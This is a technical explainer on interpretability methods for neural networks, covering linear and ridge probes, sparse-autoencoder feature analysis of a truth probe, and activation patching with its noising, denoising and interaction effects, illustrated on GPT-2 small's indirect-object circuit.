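Let $f_j$ be the number to predict for example $j$, such as a person's year of birth, and shift the activations and targets so that their averages are zero. Now describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. Because they are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each one can be worked out separately. For a single component $v$, with coordinate $z_j = v \cdot h_j$, the best weight $w_v$ minimises

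$$\sum_j (w_v z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w_v^2.$$

The second term is the regularisation penalty, and a least-squares probe with this penalty is called a ridge probe. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_v\big(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\big) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by the number of examples $n$ then gives

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

Suppose $v$ has nothing to do with the year of birth. In a finite sample the covariance still won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the typical weight is therefore

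$$\frac{\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_v^2} = \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ shrinks. The less the activations vary along an irrelevant direction, the more weight the probe puts on it.

For example, if $n = 8{,}000$, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_v = 0.01$, the typical weight from noise alone is $1/(0.01 \times 89.4)$, or about 1.1. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the denominator rises from 0.0001 to about 1.25 and the weight falls to about 0.0001. A direction with a real relation to the target, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, has a weight of 0.25 without the penalty and 0.19 with it. The ridge penalty therefore changes the probe from putting over four times as much weight on the noise as on the signal to putting about two thousand times as much on the signal as on the noise.

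This barely changes the probe's predictions, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 moves the prediction by only about 0.01. But it matters a great deal when a researcher takes $w$ as the direction in which the model represents birth years. Activations in Meta's Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, and if they vary little along enough directions, the combined weight on those directions determines where $w$ points.

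Emneby and colleagues tested this on 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", for which the model's next token gives the decade. They fitted probes to the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along it with the component from another person's. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the prediction and that decade, so lower is better. They also trained a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which directly optimises the outcome of this intervention and has its own pitfalls.

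| Direction | Probe's squared error | Variance along the direction | Intervention loss | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 0.02 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.25 | 3.83 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 8.28 | 6.4 | 0° |

Not intervening at all also gives a loss of 13.7, so the unregularised probe's direction had no useful effect on the output, even though that probe had the lowest prediction error on the data used to fit it. The other two directions roughly halved the loss. In decades, the typical error fell from about 3.7 to about 2.7 for the ridge probe and 2.5 for DAS, so even the best single direction at this layer carries only part of the effect.

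Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties $\lambda$, then chose the one with the lowest intervention loss and reported its loss on the same data. Each probe was fitted only to predict birth years, so it is still informative that one came so close to the DAS direction. But the comparison doesn't show that choosing $\lambda$ in the usual way, by accuracy on held-out examples, would have produced an equally good direction.

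Testing on held-out data would at least have revealed the problem with the unregularised probe in Llama. In a separate split of the data, its error rose from 0.05 on the training part to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. Held-out testing would not have helped in the other case, a small transformer that predicts the output of a simple random process. There the unregularised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error even on held-out data, but changing activations along its directions had almost no effect.

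The derivation covers regression probes, which predict numbers, but most probes on language models are classifiers, and Emneby and colleagues leave the logistic case to future work. If editing along a regression probe's unregularised $w$ doesn't change behaviour, that is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

### A truth probe, feature by feature

A direction can affect a model's output even if many of the features it aligns with do not. Tiwari and colleagues examined this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and recorded the activations in layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the answers depend on it to some extent.

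They then broke the direction down with a sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 features, and ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking uses $\lvert w \cdot d_i \rvert$, which measures how closely feature $i$'s direction $d_i$ lines up with the probe. The gradient ranking uses the average size of

$$\frac{\partial\,(\text{logit of "True"} - \text{logit of "False"})}{\partial f_i},$$

which measures how much a small change in the feature's strength $f_i$ would move the answer. Only 12 of the top 100 features were the same in both. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but it still leaves most of each list unshared, and the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

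Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list. Removing 16 of the features high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips don't come from a general breakdown.

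Part of this gap follows from how Tiwari and colleagues defined the groups. They formed the "probe-only" group by excluding the features to which the model's answer is most sensitive, so removing the rest should affect the answer less. The gap is also smaller in their checks than in the headline figures. Over five repetitions, removing the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

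The definition doesn't explain every result, though. The 16 features with the highest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers, so a high gradient doesn't guarantee that removing a feature will have a large effect. The 16 features best aligned with the probe, with nothing taken out, flipped 6.1%.

In the most informative comparison, which used no gradients, Tiwari and colleagues selected another 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly each feature is active as well as on its alignment with $w$. Removing these features flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The probe and the activations together were therefore enough to find features that matter. Alignment alone was a poor guide because it does not account for how active a feature is, much as the size of a least-squares weight does not reflect how little the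 activations vary along that direction.

Removing the features pushed the model towards "False" whatever the facts were, so the flips should not be read as changes in honesty. In one run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Used but hard to decode

In the opposite mismatch, a model depends on an activation from which a probe can't decode much. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles in an image. The network learned to count from 1 to 10 with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and produces its answer from an extra token called CLS.

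Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B deleted. They ran the network on the copy, but replaced the activation at object A with the one from the two-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though object A is identical in both images. The reverse replacement changed the answer from 2 to 1.

They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from an object's token. The probes did poorly in the middle layers, where replacing the token changed the answer. In the final layers they were over 90% accurate, but replacing the token no longer affected the answer. For the CLS token, probes could decode the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images.

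The result for the final layers follows partly from the architecture. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so information at an object's token can affect the answer only if attention moves it there, and by the end no layers are left in which this could happen. For the CLS token in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest, in what they describe as a preliminary account, that attention is still writing new information from the objects into it, which would override whatever the researchers had put there.

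A token can contain information that changes the count without revealing it. The activations at object A differ between the two runs only because B is present in one of them, so the difference must carry some trace of B. That trace could be something non-numerical, like "there is another object to the right", which later layers could combine with similar traces from other tokens. The probe could detect only the total count, and only if it was encoded linearly in the same way for every object in every image.

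Experiments with more objects fit this explanation. Huang and Chang took an image with a rectangle and two squares, and a copy with only the rectangle. Replacing the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3. With three squares in the original, replacing the activations of the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 in two layers. Replacing the activations of the rectangle and any two squares never raised it to 4.

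Low probe accuracy may also be due to too little training data. The dataset had 1,000 images, a quarter of them held out for testing, and the probes used one object token per image, which left 750 examples to fit a ten-way classifier on 768-dimensional activations. The same number of examples was enough for the CLS token, so the count must at least be harder to extract from the object tokens, but a nonlinear probe or one trained on more data might have done better. "Used but not decodable" always means not decodable by a particular kind of probe from a particular amount of data, since an activation can't affect the answer through information it doesn't contain.

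## What activation patching measures

Huang and Chang used activation patching when they copied an object's activation from one image's run into another's. The method needs two inputs and a measure of the output, and it gives a number for each component tested. Papers often call this number the component's importance, but it depends on the direction of the replacement and on what the rest of the model is computing.

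### One experiment, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main alternative is "John", the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

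A patching experiment takes three runs of the model, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which is the sentence above, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Neither name occurs in this prompt, so the difference should be close to zero.
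3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the one saved from the clean run.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. If LD stands for the logit difference, the normalised score for the head is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

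A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If the difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0 on the counterfactual prompt and 0.7 in the patched run, the head scores 0.2. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and researchers usually average over hundreds of pairs. A head that responds only to what the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, produces nearly the same output in both runs, so it scores close to 0.

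### The indirect-object circuit

Patching an attention head changes the input to everything downstream, so the score doesn't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching, which sends the replaced activation only to a chosen destination, such as the final logits, while the other attention heads keep their original outputs.

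They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a part of the model's computation graph that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
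| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal from what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the last position and reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
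| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when researchers disable the Name Movers |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues also checked some of these roles without patching. For instance, they computed what each Name Mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

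### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

One could instead score a patch by the probability of "Mary", or by whether "Mary" is the top prediction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue for the logit difference because each component adds a vector to the residual stream and so, apart from the final normalisation, adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. The component's effect on the probability depends on what the other components have contributed. For example, raising a token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% in one context and from 15% to 57% in another.

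The logit difference also cancels out the effects of components that raise both names' logits equally. A head that makes every name more likely would increase the probability of "Mary" without favoring "Mary" over "John".

Probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. When the counterfactual prompt contains three unrelated names, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of about 0.0005. Patching in the output of a Negative Name Mover should lower this probability, but it can barely fall any further. Zhang and Nanda found that probability detected neither of the two Negative Name Movers in this setting, while the logit difference still detected them.

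Accuracy is worse for this purpose because it changes only when the model's top answer switches between right and wrong. If the right name leads by 3.56 logits, removing a head that contributes a whole logit would rarely change the top answer. When several heads contribute, measuring accuracy can attribute the whole effect to whichever head happens to change the answer.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. Suppose the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −4 for one about the Colosseum. A patch that scrambled the Colosseum run, leaving both cities equally likely, would move the difference to 0 and score 0.5 without restoring any knowledge of Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately.

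### Noising and denoising

The three-run experiment above is denoising, because it puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run, and the researcher measures how far the logit difference falls. Noising is a form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output to remove its contribution. Other forms replace the output with zeros or with its average over many prompts.

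Heimersheim and Nanda give the usual interpretation, that denoising finds activations sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising finds activations necessary to maintain it. Two toy models show what this interpretation leaves out. Each has two parts, A and B, which both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run.

If the output is $Y = \max(A, B)$, either part is enough to make it 1. Noising A has a measured effect of 0, because B is still 1 and keeps the output at 1. Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. If the output is instead $Y = A \cdot B$, the results reverse. Noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, while denoising A leaves the output at 0 because B is still 0.

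Component A is equally involved in both models, but each method misses it in one of them. Noising tests whether a component is necessary while everything else works normally. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient while everything else processes the wrong prompt. A zero effect in either test is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the component.

A large denoising effect can also mislead. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the clean words and the clean head. Denoising only the head doesn't restore it, because the neuron still receives a random word in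 place of "Peace". Someone who used only denoising would find the last step of the mechanism and miss the earlier steps.

### Noising equals denoising plus interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact relation between the two measurements. Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the counterfactual one, and let $M(x)$ be the component's activation on $x$. $Y(x)$ is the output metric in an ordinary run on $x$, and $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the metric when the model runs on $x$ with the component's activation taken from $x'$. Then

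$$\underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \mathrm{INT},$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

The interaction effect, INT, is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from processing the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. The equation holds for any model because the extra terms cancel. For component A in the toy models, the equation gives the following values. The third row adds a model whose parts sum.

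| Output | $Y(x)$ | $Y(x', M(x))$ | $Y(x, M(x'))$ | $Y(x')$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(A, B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A \cdot B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A + B$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Interaction is negative when the parts can substitute for each other and positive when they need each other.

It arises in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component. Patching changes what one component adds to the stream but leaves everything that bypasses it as it was, and later layers then process the sum. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and counterfactual outputs, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

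$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how curved the output metric is as a function of the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later layers were linear, $\bar H$ would be zero and noising and denoising would agree. The formula also implies that the interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

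Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers whose weights come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into a network, so they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input pair in 99 of 129 such networks. A method can therefore do well on these networks without being tested on interactions.

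They call the denoising effect "pure" because it holds the bypass at its baseline, and describe noising as that effect with interaction mixed in. But the two effects are algebraically symmetric. Swapping the two prompts leaves INT unchanged and exchanges the noising and denoising effects, apart from their signs. One could equally call noising the pure effect and say that denoising leaves the interaction out. Which effect is more useful depends on whether one wants to know a component's contribution with the rest of the mechanism running or without it.

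Both measurements come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers in that field use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Judea Pearl's natural indirect effect is what patching researchers call the denoising effect, with the clean prompt as the treatment. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do.

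Pearl's and VanderWeele's definitions of the natural indirect effect can differ greatly, as in an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates a protein, and only the drug and the activated protein together can attack the disease, as in the $A \cdot B$ toy. Pearl's definition gives an indirect effect of zero through the protein, because the activated protein is useless without the drug. VanderWeele's gives the drug's whole effect, because the drug is useless without the activated protein. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling Pearl's version "pure" and VanderWeele's "total".

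### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts with three unrelated names in each counterfactual. The table shows some of the results in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Rank 1 is the most helpful head.

| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
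|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
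| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect, but the interaction cancels almost all of it, so the head ranks twelfth under noising. L9H6 ranks second under denoising but appears to be the third most harmful head in the model under noising. The eight backup heads also rank low under noising. Wang and colleagues had described four of them as behaving much like Name Movers, and these four fall from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128 under noising.

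Denoising misses a different group, all but one of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. Noising places all nine in the top 26, whereas denoising places only L5H5 there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads help detect a repeated name, and the counterfactual prompt has none. Another likely reason is that these heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend. In the counterfactual run, the Name Movers can attend only to Alice, Bob and Carol, so redirecting them barely affects the difference between "Mary" and "John".

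By the same reasoning, 2.575 probably overestimates what L9H9 normally contributes. The Negative Name Movers lower the logits of names they attend to, and "Mary" does not occur in the counterfactual prompt, so they can do little to counteract the patch.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found all the Name Movers, they ablated the three they knew of at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with those three disabled and found other heads writing the answer. They guessed that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

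Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure it by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token, with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

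Some self-repair comes from components that partly cancel what earlier ones wrote, rather than from spare heads taking over. When an earlier component is ablated, they have less to cancel, so they cancel less. The two Negative Name Movers work this way, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to them 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the three Name Movers.

Another part of the compensation is arithmetic and requires no component that detects or responds to the loss. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division scales up everything that remains, including the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider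 the figure only a rough indication.

Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can still work despite self-repair. The search only needs to establish whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects remain visible after partial compensation. This is a reasonable general expectation, but the ranks of L9H9 and L9H6 show that it can fail even for the heads that write the answer.

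### Patching several components at once

A circuit is a claim about a set of components, so testing it means patching many of them together. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint noising effect as

$$N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A, B),$$

where $N$ is the noising effect and xINT is the cross-interaction. For larger sets, there is a further term for every group of three or more. In the toy model $\max(A, B)$, ablating either part alone has no effect and ablating both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. In $A \cdot B$, ablating either part alone already has an effect of 1 and ablating both does no more damage, so it is −1. These signs are the opposite of those for INT, which makes the two easy to confuse.

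The indirect-object circuit shows how large the cross-interaction can be. Ablating its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so this isn't an artefact of averaging. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44, which leaves a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the two groups. The outside heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

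MLPs interact too. When GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Zhang and Nanda found a similar excess when they denoised MLP layers, rather than ablating them, in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, as it recalled facts. In one comparison, restoring five neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. A plot made by patching several layers at a time can therefore show a sharp peak that hardly appears when layers are patched one at a time.

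Ranking components by their individual effects cannot verify a circuit, because it doesn't test what happens when several are noised together. In a model with two components, where 1 means intact and 0 means noised, noising one at a time produces the states (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but never (0, 0). Two models can give the same outputs in the first three states and different outputs in the fourth.

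Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much patching one component at a time leaves undetermined as the number of components grows. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the components' activations and each component affects the others only linearly. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches provide at most 7 independent constraints on them. With five components, single patches provide at most 16 constraints on 56 coefficients. In real models, they found that single patches measure interactions between components poorly, but don't miss them completely.

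Wang and colleagues tested their circuit as a set. They replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages, and the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. This test measures faithfulness, but a circuit can pass it while missing relevant heads. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the original circuit. Its omissions became obvious only when they ablated further heads from both the circuit and the full model. A complete circuit should respond to every such ablation as the full model does.

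The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested samples. Their larger circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this unusually well-studied circuit is incomplete.

### Interactions as information

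Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction in patching scores as a finding about the mechanism and do not propose removing it to correct the scores. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that interactions in medicine often correspond to real processes. For example, acid reflux damages the oesophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if it stops. In this simplified account, the damage has no effect on cancer without the reflux, so the effect of reflux that passes through the damage is all interaction. An analysis that discarded the interaction would miss that the damage is reversible.

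In GPT-2 small, the interactions between pairs of heads mostly fit the known circuit. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-Inhibition heads depend on the other heads' output. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Negative Name Mover have positive cross-interactions. For example, without the S-Inhibition head L8H6, the harm done by the Negative Name Mover L10H7 falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.62.

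The backup heads fit less well. If they stand in for the Name Movers, they should matter more when the Name Movers are ablated. Two do: L10H2's noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers have almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are ablated. All four have negative interactions with the rest of the model, so a negative INT is not enough to identify a backup. These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who selected the backup heads by what they wrote directly to the logits. The noising effect also includes the heads' influence on later components.

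Kadu and colleagues tested whether a Name Mover's effect depends on the output of an S-Inhibition head. They set both heads' outputs directly, so that the S-Inhibition head could not alter what the Name Mover wrote, and compared the four combinations of original and replaced outputs. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, though individual combinations deviated by more. On 24 new prompts, the change again stayed within limits fixed in advance. The two heads' effects are therefore nearly additive, which is consistent with S-Inhibition heads working mainly by changing where Name Movers attend. Patching one head at a time could not have shown this, because it omits two of the four combinations when the Name Mover is free to respond.

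Measuring interactions doesn't remove the need to search through combinations of components, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge. The averages also don't show how much the effects vary between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effect varies by more than its mean. The interactions in GPT-2 small were relatively easy to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of the heads do, partly by disabling whole groups of them. It is an open question how much a researcher could learn from the same kind of measurements in a model whose heads have no known roles.

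## How the choice of counterfactual prompt changes patching results

All the head rankings given earlier for GPT-2 small came from one kind of counterfactual prompt, a sentence with three unrelated names. A different counterfactual would have changed some rankings a great deal, because a patch can transfer only what differs between the two runs.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between the clean prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the counterfactual "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that process which person the sentence is about. It can't find the ones that make the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for a country as the answer. The same clean prompt can also be used to study different things, depending on the counterfactual. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from an Italian translation shows where the model stores the language,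 while activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it processes the landmark.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces each component's contribution to the residual stream without a counterfactual prompt, which gives some idea of what patching misses. On the indirect-object task, this method recovered most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with several others that contributed to nearly every prediction. A comparison with other sentence templates removed the extra heads from the results. The Previous Token heads in the published circuit also mattered for the other templates, so they aren't specific to indirect objects.

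### Noise or a different word

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues popularised a way of patching that needs no second prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with another of the same length, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers produced a sharper peak than adding noise.

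Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation, and they looked for signs of this in the indirect-object circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they altered only the second "John", either replacing it with "Mary" or adding noise to it. On clean prompts, the Name Mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacement makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to it in the same way. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference back to only 0.49 after noise, compared with 1.04 after replacement. Noise also made a Duplicate Token head look harmful, although that head helps on ordinary sentences.

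Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that noise also hides the fact that the word is a name. The two runs then differ in more ways than runs on two ordinary sentences would, and restoring one group of heads can't undo all the differences. Either way, replacing words makes it much clearer what the patch is supposed to restore, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it wherever suitable words exist.

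### Which words to replace

A researcher who replaces words in the prompt still has to choose the replacements. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the sentence above, which has the pattern "Mary and John … John".

| Counterfactual | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Which names occur |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its position |
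| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All of the above |

When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", denoising detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads, which control where the Name Movers attend, but only one of the three Name Movers, which write the answer. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the second "John", it detected all three Name Movers, both Negative Name Movers and nothing else. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have missed either most of the Name Movers or all of the S-Inhibition heads.

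Noising placed all four Induction heads among the 26 most helpful heads when the counterfactual used three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all four drop out of the top 26 when the counterfactual swaps the names instead. The swapped sentence, unlike the one with unrelated names, still repeats a name, so patching from it largely replaces the heads' repetition signal with a similar one.

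How the names are swapped probably matters too. If "Mary" and "John" trade places everywhere, the repeated name is still the second of the two to appear. Zhang and Nanda changed only the final name in the prompt, which makes the first name the repeated one, and they still detected one Induction head.

### Distance and curvature

Swapping the names also raised the rank correlation between noising and denoising over all heads to 0.919, from 0.509 with unrelated names. This closer agreement would have been a misleading check on the swap, because the noising ranking no longer picked out the Induction heads.

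Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the better agreement with an upper bound that follows from their formula for the interaction effect:

$$\lvert \mathrm{INT} \rvert \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max_{z \in P} \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert.$$

As before, $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in its bypass. $\Psi$ is the output metric as a function of the residual stream $z$, and $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the values of $z$ in the four runs. The last factor is therefore the metric's maximum curvature within $P$.

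The simplest curved function shows why similar prompts help. If $\Psi(z) = z^2$, and $z$ is the sum of a component's output $h$ and a bypass $r$, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = (r+h)^2 - (r'+h)^2 - (r+h')^2 + (r'+h')^2 = 2(r-r')(h-h').$$

Halving both changes divides the interaction by four but typically reduces the component's own effect only by about half. As the prompts get closer, the interaction therefore becomes small relative to the effects, and noising and denoising give increasingly similar results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their counterfactual values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected when only $\delta_M$ varies.

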